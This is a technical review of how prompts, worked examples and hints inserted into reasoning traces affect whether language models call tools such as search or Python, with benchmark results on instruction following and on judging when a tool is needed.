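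Under this rule, the subject of the question determines whether the model searches, whereas the Search-o1 example depends on the model noticing a gap in its knowledge. Anthropic explains in the rule that partial background makes an outdated answer sound authoritative, so "familiarity is not a reason to skip the search". An instruction to search when unsure would not apply when a model is sure of something that stopped being true last month. A rule about subjects can cover that case, but only for subjects the developer anticipated.

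The user's wording can also change whether a model acts. Anthropic notes that when a user asks Claude to "suggest some changes" to a function, it sometimes only suggests them, even if the user wanted them made. Asking it to "change this function" gets the edit made. A developer can change the default by adding a paragraph to the system prompt that tells Claude either to make changes unless told otherwise or to wait for a clear request.

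GPT-6 Astra follows instructions more closely than earlier models and is more sensitive to text in its input. Agents often load "skills", files of instructions for a particular kind of work. OpenAI warns that unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill may cause the model to pause and leave the work unfinished. OpenAI strongly recommends checking every skill and stating that the user's instructions take precedence when they conflict with a skill's.

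Anthropic found such conflicts in Claude Code, where a single request could contain both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". In July 2026 the company said it had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. It also stopped repeating instructions. Earlier Claude models sometimes needed to see an instruction twice, or followed it better near the end of the input, so guidance on a tool might appear in both the system prompt and the tool's description. Anthropic now puts it only in the description.

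That result comes from models trained heavily in coding and tool use. A model that has never seen the tool format still needs the strings in its prompt, and Search-o1's closing reminder adds little text. Anthropic also still recommends some repetition. In long coding tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 may request files one at a time when it could request several together. Anthropic suggests a single sentence that asks the model to list what it needs and request every independent item at once. The harness repeats this sentence after each round of tool results.

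### What worked examples teach

ReAct made worked examples the standard way to introduce tools. Its question-answering prompts included a few complete solutions written by hand. Each solution was a series of labelled lines: "Thought" for what was missing, "Action" for an operation such as a search, with its input in brackets, and "Observation" for the text that came back. A new question followed the last solution. The model continued the pattern by writing a thought and an action, and the harness ran the action and supplied the observation.

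Solutions like these teach the format of a call and the sort of input a tool expects. They also show where calls belong, because each action follows a thought that explains it. The models of 2022 needed to see the thoughts too, since they did not reason at length by default, but a modern reasoning model writes a trace without being shown one. Anthropic warns that some Claude models may decline a prompt that asks them to write out their reasoning between tags, so a ReAct prompt copied from 2022 can fail on them for reasons unrelated to tools.

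According to OpenAI's 2025 guide to o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models generally gain less from examples, but examples can still help with tool calls, especially when a model struggles to construct a function's inputs. The best measurement of this benefit comes from Anthropic's internal tests, in which accuracy on complex inputs rose from 72% to 90% when tool definitions included sample inputs. These go in an optional field called `input_examples` and must be valid under the tool's schema.

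A schema can declare that a date field holds text and that a contact field is optional, but it is a poor way to convey that a company writes dates with the year first, or that an urgent bug report should include a contact while a routine request should not. Two or three sample inputs show both conventions. Examples help less for a tool with a single obvious input, such as a search query, because there is little to get wrong.

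The newest Anthropic advice seems to contradict this. The July 2026 article describes giving examples of tool use as the old "number one rule", and reports that examples now limit the newest models to "a certain exploration space". It recommends designing more expressive inputs instead, like the to-do tool's status field. Yet Anthropic's general guide still calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure, and notes that they work for models that reason. Both could be right if they concern examples with different purposes. Sample inputs supply details that a model cannot work out, while a complete demonstration of solving a task also suggests a method, and a strong model may have a better one. Anthropic has published no figures for the limiting effect, so a developer would have to test it by removing the examples and comparing results.

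Ye and colleagues' in-context reinforcement learning uses examples only as temporary support during training. They took three questions from the web and had GPT-5.2 write a worked solution with searches for each. The prompt included all three solutions at the start of training, then two, then none. The reward was based 80% on a correct answer and 20% on following the format, and the format portion included a small penalty for never searching.

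When the team removed the last examples, the model's responses first became shorter and then grew again, and the number of valid tool calls rose. The model had learned to make calls without the pattern it had earlier copied from its input. After training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 49.1% on the five question sets, compared with 23.2% for the frozen model using the Search-o1 method. That gap reflects the whole training process, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the examples alone.

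Ye and colleagues also tried a slower withdrawal, from three examples to two, one and none. Accuracy on TriviaQA was 20.8% on this schedule and 75.4% on the shorter one. They conclude that the stage with one example encouraged the model to stop searching too early, and over 80% of its questions did end within two searches. But the same model scored 40.8% before training and without search. Since training roughly halved that score, something larger probably went wrong, and the comparison is poor evidence about the right number of examples.

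### What worked examples wrongly teach

A model continues patterns in its input, and it can't always distinguish the parts of an example that the developer meant it to follow from the rest. Literal copying is the simplest failure. Anthropic's sample answer for Claude Fable 5.1 users contains two bracketed lines that stand for web searches. Anthropic tells developers to replace the bracketed name with that of their own tool, so that the model treats the lines as a record of tool use. Otherwise the model might write the bracketed text into its answer, where no harness would recognise it as a call. The placeholder queries in the Search-o1 prompt carry a similar risk.

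Replacing the placeholders with real queries would remove that risk but create others. If the example is about chemistry, the model may write queries in the same style for a question about pop music. If every example contains exactly two searches, the model may treat two as the normal number. And if every example uses the tool, the prompt has no example of a question that the model should answer directly.

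The choice of examples therefore affects the results, sometimes greatly. Hsieh and colleagues found large differences in accuracy between example sets of the same size, for instance with five examples on ScienceQA and two on NLVRv2. Documentation made the models much less dependent on the number of examples. It describes everything a tool can do without favouring one use, and it usually exists already because someone wrote it for human programmers.

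Anthropic advises choosing examples that resemble the real task, vary enough to prevent accidental patterns, and sit inside tags that separate them from the instructions. Its sample answer for Claude Fable 5.1 also includes a sentence explaining why the answer is correct. This shows the model which feature matters, in that case summarising two newspapers by where they agree and differ. For tool calls, a developer could add similar explanations to two examples, one in which the model searches because the fact may have changed and one in which it answers directly because the fact cannot have changed.

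## Inserting hints into the reasoning when instructions are ignored

Some reasoning models ignore instructions to use a tool. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) found this in *START* when they tried to get frozen models to run Python during long reasoning traces. They tested three kinds of prompt. The direct prompt was a one-sentence instruction to combine natural-language reasoning with programs. The detailed prompt, adapted from Search-o1, explained how to use the tool. The in-context prompt contained worked examples in the required format.

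The team tried these prompts on QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, with problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. Neither model ran code during its reasoning. The team had no success with OpenAI's o1-mini either, but OpenAI hides that model's reasoning, so they could only check whether the visible summary contained a Python call.

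This is puzzling because a similar prompt had led QwQ-32B-Preview to write search queries inside its trace. Li, Xue and colleagues suggest that reasoning models lose some of their general ability to follow instructions because developers train them almost entirely on solving problems. Two benchmarks from 2025 test parts of that explanation.

### How often reasoning models follow instructions

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a benchmark of 420 mathematics problems ranging from primary-school sums to AIME questions. Each problem comes with one, two or three constraints on the answer, such as a word limit, a required language or a ban on commas, and a short program checks whether the answer meets them. The best of 23 models, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on 50.7% of the problems. QwQ-32B, the successor to QwQ-32B-Preview, did so on 40.2%.

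Fu and colleagues also trained four small models to reason, using standard recipes for imitation, reinforcement learning or both. All four then followed constraints less often than the original models. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 16.0% to between 7.6% and 10.5%, while the other three lost at most about two points. This supports the START team's explanation only modestly, because the original models followed constraints so rarely that they had little room to get worse.

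Longer reasoning traces seem to make models more likely to ignore instructions. Fu and colleagues lengthened a small model's reasoning by adding "Wait" each time it tried to stop, and its compliance declined steadily as they went from two additions to eight. They think the extra text separates the instruction from the answer it applies to. To test this, they added "Wait" at the end of the trace and then repeated the constraint, so that it was close to where the model had to apply it. Qwen3-32B's compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, although its share of correct solutions fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

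MathIF tests only the answer, but a prompt-only tool call has to appear inside the reasoning. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu et al., 2025) measured whether models follow instructions in their reasoning. It paired each of 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense with one of six types of instruction: reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, use JSON format, use only capital letters, or use no commas. Six open-weight models received every pair twice, once with the instruction applied to the reasoning trace and once with it applied to reasoning written out in the visible answer.

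On average, the models complied in 15.6% of traces and 57.3% of answers. The best at following instructions in its answers, Qwen3-235B, scored 78.7% there and 25.0% in its reasoning. The type of instruction made a large difference:

| Instruction about the reasoning | Result |
|---|---|
| Use a given language | At least 27% for every model, 100% for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Use JSON format | 0% for every model |
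| Use only capital letters | 0% for every model |

Even a score of 27% may be no better than a model would get by ignoring the instruction. The required language was English in 14 of the 52 language questions, so a model that always reasoned in English would score 27%. Similarly, Kwon and colleagues set the word limits so that about a fifth of ordinary traces would meet them.

Compliance in the trace also tended to be lower on harder question sets, but each model's correlation is based on only five sets. When Kwon and colleagues told the models that their reasoning had broken the instruction and let them try again, compliance improved but stayed below 45% for every model.

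Newer models generally still ignore many instructions about their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) reports that the frontier models among the 13 tested followed such instructions in between 0.1% and 15.4% of traces. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) measured about 50% for the newer open-weight model GLM-5.2 and found that most failures in their tests began with the first token of the reasoning.

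### Why a search prompt worked and a Python prompt did not

The benchmarks make the failures reported in START less surprising, but they don't explain why the search prompt worked. If reasoning training made models ignore their prompts, QwQ-32B-Preview would not have searched. DeepSeek-R1 followed every instruction about which language to reason in, so instructions can shape its reasoning trace too.

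The benchmarks also differ from tool calling in how often a model must depart from its habits. A model reasoning in capital letters must do so at every word, and one lapse counts as a failure, while a tool call requires it only once, at any suitable point. A model could therefore score zero on capital letters and still call tools reliably.

A narrower explanation fits both results. The search prompt could build on QwQ's existing tendency to write about looking things up. On mathematics problems, QwQ had learned to calculate in words, which does not naturally lead to requesting an interpreter. Li, Xue and colleagues did not compare search and code prompts directly, so this remains a guess. One test would be to offer the same model both tools on a set of questions, some needing a fact and others a long calculation.

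### How an inserted hint produces a call

The START team's remedy was to stop relying on the prompt and write part of the reasoning for the model. They call it Hint-infer. An inserted hint is a sentence that the harness adds to the model's own trace. The basic version works like this:

1. The harness runs the model and watches for a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", or for the token that ends the reasoning.
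2. When one appears, the harness may stop the model. If the model was about to end its reasoning, the harness leaves out the ending token.
3. The harness adds a sentence such as "maybe using python here is a good idea", followed by an opening code fence, which is three backticks and the word "python".
4. The model continues from the longer text. That text now ends inside a Python block, so the most likely next tokens are code.
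5. When the model closes the block, the harness runs the code and adds the output to the trace. The model then goes on reasoning.

Li, Xue and colleagues chose "Wait" and "Alternatively" after counting the linking words in QwQ's traces. These words often come just before the model questions its work or tries another method, so a suggestion to use Python reads naturally there. The harness picks among these places at random.

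The team wrote several hints for mathematics, each with a different purpose, such as carrying out a complex calculation, checking an approach, testing the logic or trying another method. A short sentence and the code fence were enough for these problems. Programming problems needed a more detailed hint that prompts the model to recall the sample inputs from the problem statement and includes a code template for running a solution on them and comparing the results with the expected output.

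A coin problem in the START paper shows the sort of moment at which this can help. The task is to find the largest amount that coins worth 6, 10 and 15 cents cannot make. The trace considers a formula that doesn't apply, then starts listing possible sums by hand. After a sentence beginning "Wait, I can use Python", a short program finds the answer, 29 cents. (This trace comes from the model that the team later fine-tuned on hinted examples, which had learned to write such sentences itself.)

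Most of the hint's effect comes from the code fence. The harness writes the opening of the call, which is the part a frozen model is least likely to write by itself, and the model only has to continue the code.

Li, Xue and colleagues report that hints produced Python code with 100% success. The harness had already opened the code block, so this result mainly shows that the model could fill it. It does not show that the model would have called the tool by itself, that the code ran without errors, or that the problem needed code. It does show that QwQ-32B-Preview could write code in the middle of its reasoning, so inability does not explain why the prompts failed. The model almost never started writing code without a hint.

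### When the model does not take up the hint

A hint without a code fence is less reliable. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) inserted mathematical hints into the traces of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking while it worked on competition problems. They wanted training examples for a smaller model. A second model, which had the reference solution, checked the work, cut the trace back to its last useful step and wrote a hint about what to do next.

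In early runs, the reasoning model often responded in one of two unhelpful ways. It either ended its reasoning at once, or began the next paragraph with a word such as "But" or "Actually" and went back to its previous approach. The team took three measures against this:

- They rewrote each hint in the style of the model's own reasoning.
- They opened each hint with a statement that the reasoning was not finished, then a check to carry out and usually several specific questions.
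- For the first 200 tokens after a hint, they blocked the token that ends the reasoning, along with a list of words that tend to introduce a change of direction.

These measures helped but did not solve the problem. The loop produced an acceptable solution for 2,130 of 2,500 problems, including 768 that the model solved without a hint. On the remaining 370, the model ignored or contradicted every hint until the attempts ran out, even though the strongest hints included the step it was stuck on, already worked out.

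The hints in START probably avoid this because they end inside a code block. A sentence of advice can be followed by "But", whereas few continuations except code are plausible after an opening code fence. The model can still write useless code or ignore the output. If a tool harness inserts a sentence without a fence, temporarily blocking the end-of-reasoning token could also help, provided the developer controls token selection.

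Models also differ in how strongly inserted text affects them. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested three models that normally included a particular expected item in over 99% of their responses. When text steering them away from that item was inserted into their reasoning, the two Qwen models included it in fewer than 15% of responses. DeepSeek-R1 included it in about 26% when the inserted text was extreme and in 44% when it was plausible. A hint that works on one model may therefore need rewording for another.

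Very short insertions can be enough. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen et al., 2026) used Qwen3-32B, which followed 13% of ReasonIF's instructions before training. To make training examples, an editing program found the first place where a trace broke the instruction, replaced the text there and let the model continue. The average replacement was shorter than two tokens.

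But one replacement was not always enough. In their illustration, the model has to reason in Chinese and answer in English. It starts reasoning in English, so the editor inserts Chinese text, repeatedly if necessary, until the model continues in Chinese. The model then writes its answer in Chinese too, and the editor has to correct that. Inserted text affects everything after it, including parts the developer wanted to leave alone.

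### What the hints did for accuracy

Li, Xue and colleagues measured whether tool calls improved the answers of QwQ-32B-Preview without further training. They placed hints only at the end of the reasoning, to avoid interrupting it. Each time the model was about to stop, the harness added another hint, for up to three rounds. On mathematics and science questions, the hints were instructions to check the approach with Python, to check the understanding and reasoning again, and to think more deeply with Python's help.

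| Test | No hints | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 47.1% | 47.1% | 53.3% |
| AMC 2023 (an easier competition) | 80.0% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 92.5% |
| MATH500 (school mathematics) | 90.6% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 92.4% |
| GPQA | 58.5% | 58.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 41.4% | 42.0% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

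The large gain on AIME 2024 comes from only three more correct answers, 18 instead of 15, because each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. If no other answers changed, chance alone would turn all three from wrong to right one time in eight. The 47.1% for AIME 2025 must contain an error or come from a different count, since no whole number of correct answers out of 30 gives that percentage.

The gain of 0.6 points on LiveCodeBench amounts to at most one of the 112 problems. The hints had the model test its program only on the sample inputs from the problem statement, and a program can pass those and still fail the hidden tests.

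No score in the table fell below its starting point, so a small real benefit is likely, at least in mathematics. Some of the gain could come from extra reasoning alone, because every hint gives the model both a tool and more time to think, and the harness never adds "Wait" without Python for comparison. The fine-tuned START model scored higher than frozen QwQ on all six tests when neither received hints.

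### One sentence at the start of the reasoning

A gentler method is to write only the first sentence of the model's reasoning and let the model write the rest. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe this in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, as part of CoRT, a system for training models to use Python. They gave DeepSeek-R1 a long prompt about using code, then started its reasoning with a sentence that began with "Okay" and proposed solving the problem "step by step using multiple python code calls". The harness placed this sentence directly after the tag that opens the reasoning, without a code fence.

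On 100 mathematics problems, this opening sentence raised the trigger rate from 50% to 90%. Sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain a gap that wide, even with so few problems. If every sentence boundary has the same small, independent chance of starting a call, the increase requires multiplying that chance by about 3.3 (ln 0.1 ÷ ln 0.5), however long the trace is, so the opening sentence does not have to make a call likely at any particular point.

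The position also makes sense because most failures to follow instructions about reasoning begin with the first token. The harness writes the start of the reasoning, and the model then continues a trace in which it seems to have already planned to use Python.

The 50% starting rate is harder to explain. In March 2025, Li, Xue and colleagues reported no success in prompting DeepSeek-R1 to run code in its reasoning. Seven months later, CoRT's authors got code from the same model on half of the problems before adding any hint. Chengpeng Li is the first author of both papers, and neither paper explains the difference. Several things could account for it:

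- **The prompt.** CoRT's prompt is much longer than START's one-sentence request. It describes how to write a Python block, shows how output will appear, asks for several calls and lists seven Python libraries with their uses. It also uses ordinary code fences, which are familiar to any model that has read programming websites.
- **The problems.** The START team used AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench. CoRT's 100 problems came from a separate set of 820 mathematics problems, which may suit code better.
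- **The counting.** The START team wanted calls inside long reasoning. CoRT's "code triggering rate" may include any response containing Python, even if the code appears late or only checks a finished answer.
- **The meaning of "success".** The START paper gives no trigger rates for its failed prompts. The team may have considered a prompt unsuccessful if it worked only occasionally.

The most likely causes of the disagreement seem to be the prompts and the way calls were counted, since both could turn a low rate into a moderate one without any change in the model. CoRT also mentions an earlier project, STILL3, that used prompting to collect reasoning that includes code. The START result is therefore too strong as a general statement about DeepSeek-R1. Together, the two papers suggest that a good prompt can get the model to run code on some problems, but not reliably. Running both papers'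 prompts on the same problems, with the same definition of a call, would settle most of the disagreement.

### What the hint takes away from the model

A model that calls a tool on its own decides whether it needs the tool and when to use it. Inserting a hint with an open code fence removes both decisions. The model still chooses what to compute and how to use the result, but the number of calls no longer indicates how much it needed the tool. With START's method, the model uses Python whether a problem takes two lines of algebra or a search through thousands of cases.

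Random placement can also interrupt a line of reasoning that was about to succeed, which Li, Xue and colleagues list among the method's limitations. "Wait" can introduce a real doubt about a calculation, but reasoning models also write it when nothing is in doubt, and a hint may be inserted in either case. Inserting the hint at the end of the reasoning avoids the interruption, but by then the model has already done the calculation in words, and Python can only check it.

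CoRT's opening sentence lets the model decide when to use code, and the model often chooses badly. Li, Tang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 tended to work through complex calculations in words before turning to code. After they fine-tuned a smaller model on such traces, most of its code checked results it had already reached (68% by one figure in their paper, 82% by another).

They then tried inserting hints where the model needed them. When it began a tedious calculation by hand, they added a sentence suggesting Python, followed by an opening code fence. On one problem about the volumes of two solids, inserted hints shortened the trace by about 5,000 tokens, and the answer was still correct. Part of that reduction came from another hint, which discouraged the model from rechecking Python's results.

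Finding those places was the difficult part. Li, Tang and colleagues first asked DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 to choose them, but the choices were not precise enough, so people read the traces for 30 problems and inserted the hints by hand. That works for making a small training set, but not for a harness that has to respond while a user waits.

A program can use the model's uncertainty as a rough guide to where a hint belongs. In *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026), a training system tries START's hints at the points where the model's next-token probabilities are most spread out, then inserts a hint at the most promising one. This is more selective than choosing a "Wait" at random, although the model can be uncertain about wording rather than arithmetic.

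A developer with a frozen model can also combine the methods. The harness could add CoRT's sentence at the start, let the model reason freely, and insert a hint with a code fence only if the reasoning is about to end without a call. This would keep the model's own timing whenever it makes a call. But it would still run unnecessary code on every problem the model had correctly solved without one, unless the harness could detect which problems those were.

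## How well the model judges whether a tool is needed

To detect which problems a model can solve alone, a developer must define when it needs a tool. Older benchmarks had people or a strong model label each question once, and applied that label to every model they tested. This works for a question about today's weather, which always needs a tool, but not for 504 × 61, which a large model may compute reliably while a small one often gets it wrong. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead defines need by what each model can do without the tool.

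### Necessary, unnecessary and missed calls

Their test gives the model the same question ten times with no tool, and with some randomness in its choice of tokens. If all ten answers are right, that model doesn't need a tool for that question. A single wrong answer means that it does. The model then gets the question again with a tool available, which leads to one of four outcomes:

| | The model calls the tool | The model answers alone |
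|---|---|---|
| **It needs the tool** | Necessary call | Missed call |
| **It does not need the tool** | Unnecessary call | Justified direct answer |

Cheng and colleagues ran the test on four small models, using 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator and 817 factual questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark with a search tool. The models made the wrong decision on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. The table gives each error as a share of all questions.

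| Model | Arithmetic: unnecessary | Arithmetic: missed | Factual: unnecessary | Factual: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% | 23.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0% | 39.0% | 12.7% | 20.1% |

Qwen3-8B used the calculator far too often but searched too little, so a general instruction to call tools less would have helped with arithmetic and hurt on factual questions.

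Requiring ten correct answers in a row is a strict test of whether a model can do without a tool. A model that gets a question right 95% of the time passes only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so some "missed" calls are on questions the model would almost certainly have answered correctly. Raising the number of runs from five to fifteen increased the share of arithmetic problems that needed a tool from 26.2% to 34.7%, averaged over the models. The strict test makes sense for a free calculator, but a developer using a paid search might accept an occasional wrong answer and count fewer calls as necessary.

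A model can also need a tool and still not benefit from it. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) separate need from utility, which they define as the model's score when it has to use the tool minus its score without it. They asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to write a paragraph about each of 500 people, places and things taken from real ChatGPT conversations. Without search, the model's factual score was below their threshold on 350 of these, and searching moved 44% of the 350 into a higher score band. On the other 150, where the model had done well without search, searching moved 32% into a lower band.

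One of these was "Sky Blue". Without search, the model described the colour, and every claim was correct. The search results were mostly about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, so the model wrote about football, and the share of correct claims fell to 58%.

In an extreme case, Llama-3.2-3B solved 17% of a set of multiplication problems on its own and none when it had to use a calculator. It needed help with the other 83% but could not solve them with the calculator.

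### What accuracy hides

Accuracy can hide both unnecessary tool calls and missed ones. A model often still answers correctly after a call it didn't need, and it may guess correctly after skipping one it did. When tools help on average, accuracy can rise even if many of the model's decisions about when to call them are wrong.

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, without a tool, with a compulsory tool, and with a tool it could choose whether to use. They then worked out the best policy in hindsight, which calls the tool only on the questions where it raised the score.

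| Task | Score without tool | Score with free choice | Share of tasks with a call | Best score in hindsight | Share of calls in the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication (calculator) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 66% | 1.00 | 1% |
| Word problems with large numbers (calculator) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 29% | 0.76 | 4% |
| Short factual questions (search) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 49% | 0.76 | 11% |
| Paragraphs about entities (search) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.94 | 39% |

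On multiplication, the score was perfect even though nearly all the calls were unnecessary. On the paragraphs, the call rate was close to the ideal, but the score was no better than if the model had never searched. GPT-5.5 searched for some things it already knew and skipped others where searching would have helped, which the number of calls doesn't show. On the short factual questions, requiring search lowered the score from 0.65 to 0.57.

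The best scores in hindsight are somewhat too high because they take the better of two runs for each question. GPT-5.5's answers vary between runs, so part of the gain is luck. The experiment also capped outputs at 512 tokens, which gives a reasoning model little room to solve a problem without a tool. Neither weakness explains the multiplication result, where the model made almost no errors for a tool to correct.

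An earlier attempt to measure unnecessary calls came from Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*. Their tool overuse rate is

*O* = *α* · *β*,

where *α* is the share of questions the model answers correctly without tools, and *β* is the share of those on which it calls a tool anyway. With Cheng and colleagues' arithmetic counts, Qwen3-8B could do 3,422 of 4,000 problems alone, so *α* is 85.6%. It called the calculator on 1,526 of those, so *β* is 44.6%. The product is 38.2%, the same as the figure for unnecessary calls in the earlier table. The rate leaves out missed calls, so a model that never used a tool would get a perfect zero.

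Llama-3.1-8B's overuse rate was above 50% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Qian and colleagues also gave two GPT-based agent programs 50 GSM8K questions that needed no tools and instructed the programs to use tools only when necessary. XAgent made 44 calls, 35 of them to a file system, partly to save results unnecessarily. AgentGPT ran Python 16 times, sometimes after it already had the answer. Both took about ten times as long as the GPT model alone. The team then fine-tuned models on examples with explanations of why each step does or doesn't need a tool, which cut tool use by 24% and improved performance.

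### The When2Tool benchmark

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents When2Tool, a benchmark that tests the decision to call a tool under controlled conditions. It has 18 environments, each with simulated tools and its own tasks. Fifteen involve a single question, and three involve a chain of three steps in which each result feeds the next. The test set has 50 easy, 50 medium and 50 hard tasks per environment, or 2,700 in total. The answers are exact numbers, strings or lists, so a program can mark them.

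The environments cover three kinds of need:

| Question for the model | Easy example | Hard example |
|---|---|---|
| Can I compute this? | 20 + 20 | A product of numbers in the billions and trillions |
| Do I know this? | The capital of France | The year of the "Accord of Velmorath", an invented treaty |
| Can I carry out the steps reliably? | The output of print(2+3) | The output of a program with a long loop |

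Because the facts are invented, a model can't have learned the answers in training. Some sample answers in the paper are wrong (one cipher decodes to CLIENT, but the listed answer is CIPHER), but the best models score about 94% with tools, so the answers in the test must be mostly right.

Sun and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion weights, and two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion. Without tools, the six models solved an average of 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones. Qwen3-32B solved 82.8% of the easy tasks and Qwen3-1.7B only 37.0%, so a small enough model often needs a tool even for an "easy" task.

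When given tools but no guidance on when to use them, the models averaged 0.94 to 1.95 calls per task on the 2,250 single-question tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks, although it can solve about three quarters of easy tasks without tools. Only one environment, a document search, requires two calls, so many of Llama's calls must have been unnecessary. The paper also cites Qwen3-1.7B's 864 calls on easy tasks as overuse, but this is weaker evidence because that model fails most easy tasks without tools.

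### What a change of instructions does

The team compared five versions of the prompt. One required tool use, one gave no guidance (the default), one said to use tools only if necessary, one called them expensive and asked the model to use them sparingly, and one banned them.

Averaged over the six models, the instruction "only if necessary" removed only 0.06 tool calls per task and lowered accuracy by one point. "Use sparingly" removed 0.46 calls per task and lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. Banning tool calls removed 0.71 per task and lowered accuracy by 28.7 points, though some models still made calls, including 451 by Qwen3-32B.

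To compare these trade-offs, Sun and colleagues divide the change in accuracy by the number of calls saved per task. For Qwen3-4B on medium tasks, "use sparingly" lowered accuracy by 20.7 points and saved 0.86 calls per task:

−20.7 ÷ 0.86 ≈ −24 points per call saved.

Per 100 tasks, there were 86 fewer calls and about 21 more wrong answers, or roughly one extra mistake for every four calls saved. Accuracy fell 17.3 points on easy tasks, about one extra mistake for every six calls saved, and 42.4 points on hard tasks, one for every two to three calls saved.

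Sun and colleagues conclude that the instruction suppresses necessary and unnecessary calls alike. The instruction does more harm on harder tasks, but that alone doesn't prove their conclusion. The tool matters more on those tasks, so even calls dropped at random would hurt more there. The number of calls removed is better evidence. Across the six models, "use sparingly" removed 0.55 calls per easy task, 0.47 per medium task and 0.35 per hard task. The models cut more calls where the tool mattered less, but they also cut many that they needed.

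The averages also combine models that reacted very differently:

| Model | Default calls per task | Calls saved by "use sparingly" | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.20 | about 0.5 | −18.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.94 | 0.73 | −18.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.98 | 0.53 | −16.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.07 | 0.22 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.65 | 0.37 | +2.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.95 | 0.42 | +1.1 |

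The three smaller Qwen models lost a lot of accuracy, while Qwen3-32B lost little. Both Llama models became slightly more accurate, probably because they had been making many unnecessary calls. The claim that prompting forces a bad trade-off between tool use and accuracy is therefore true of half the models tested. A developer whose model makes nearly two calls per simple question could reasonably try the instruction first.

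Making tools mandatory also had mixed effects. On the 450 three-step tasks, Llama-3.3-70B made about 2.2 calls per task by default, with 62.4% accuracy. The mandatory prompt raised this to 2.8 calls and 77.8%, so the model had been missing necessary calls. For Qwen3-4B, the same prompt increased the calls from 3.8 to 4.4 per task and lowered accuracy from 82.1% to 76.1%.

In a separate experiment, Qwen3-4B answered questions from six sets used to evaluate Search-o1. Oddly, on 250 questions from HotpotQA, which usually require two facts, it made 802 searches by default but only 367 when the prompt called tool use mandatory, with 26.0% accuracy both times. Searches also fell by about half on three other sets of multi-step questions. On Natural Questions, which has simpler questions, the mandatory prompt produced 252 searches for 250 questions.

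Based on that last figure, the model may treat "mandatory" as a requirement to search once and stop after meeting it, though the researchers didn't test this explanation. Without the instruction, it would have no such stopping point and would continue searching. "Only if necessary" had the opposite effect on Natural Questions, raising the number of searches from 263 to 377. Developers can't safely predict an instruction's effect from its ordinary meaning, so they should count calls before and after adding it.

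Stating a budget in the prompt doesn't reliably limit calls either. Wu and colleagues gave models the price of a call, a total budget of $10,000, and the number of questions answered and calls made so far. When the prompt also gave the number of calls remaining, most models called less as the price rose, but they still tended to exceed the limit. When the models had to work out the remaining number themselves, none kept within the budget. The models also often called the tool on questions where it helped little. A harness can enforce the limit by refusing further calls, as Search-o1's does, but this doesn't help the model choose which questions to use its calls on.

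### Asking the model to reason about need first

Another approach is to ask the model, before it acts, to consider whether it can solve the task directly. Sun and colleagues added this step to each of their five prompts.

Adding a reasoning step helped some of the Qwen models. With the "use sparingly" instruction, Qwen3-14B made 1,020 calls and got 77.3% of the single-question tasks right. With the reasoning step added, it made 1,034 calls and got 85.5% right. The number of calls barely changed, so the model either chose better occasions for them or solved more tasks alone because it had written out some working. The results don't show which. The accuracy lost per call saved fell from 14.9 to 6.6 points on easy tasks, but was still 34.7 points on hard tasks.

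With the default prompt, the same reasoning step cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 79.5% to 31.2% and that of Llama-3.3-70B from 83.1% to 47.9%. The models described tool calls but didn't write them in a valid format, so the harness had nothing to run. Llama-3.3-70B made no calls in 2,250 tasks. Its accuracy rose to 54.8% when the prompt combined the reasoning step with a ban on tools, presumably because it then tried to answer the question itself.

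This collapse is mostly a failure of format, because the models' output often indicated that a tool was needed but didn't include a properly written call. A harness could probably recover some of the loss by detecting an announced call and prompting the model to write it properly, though Sun and colleagues don't report trying this.

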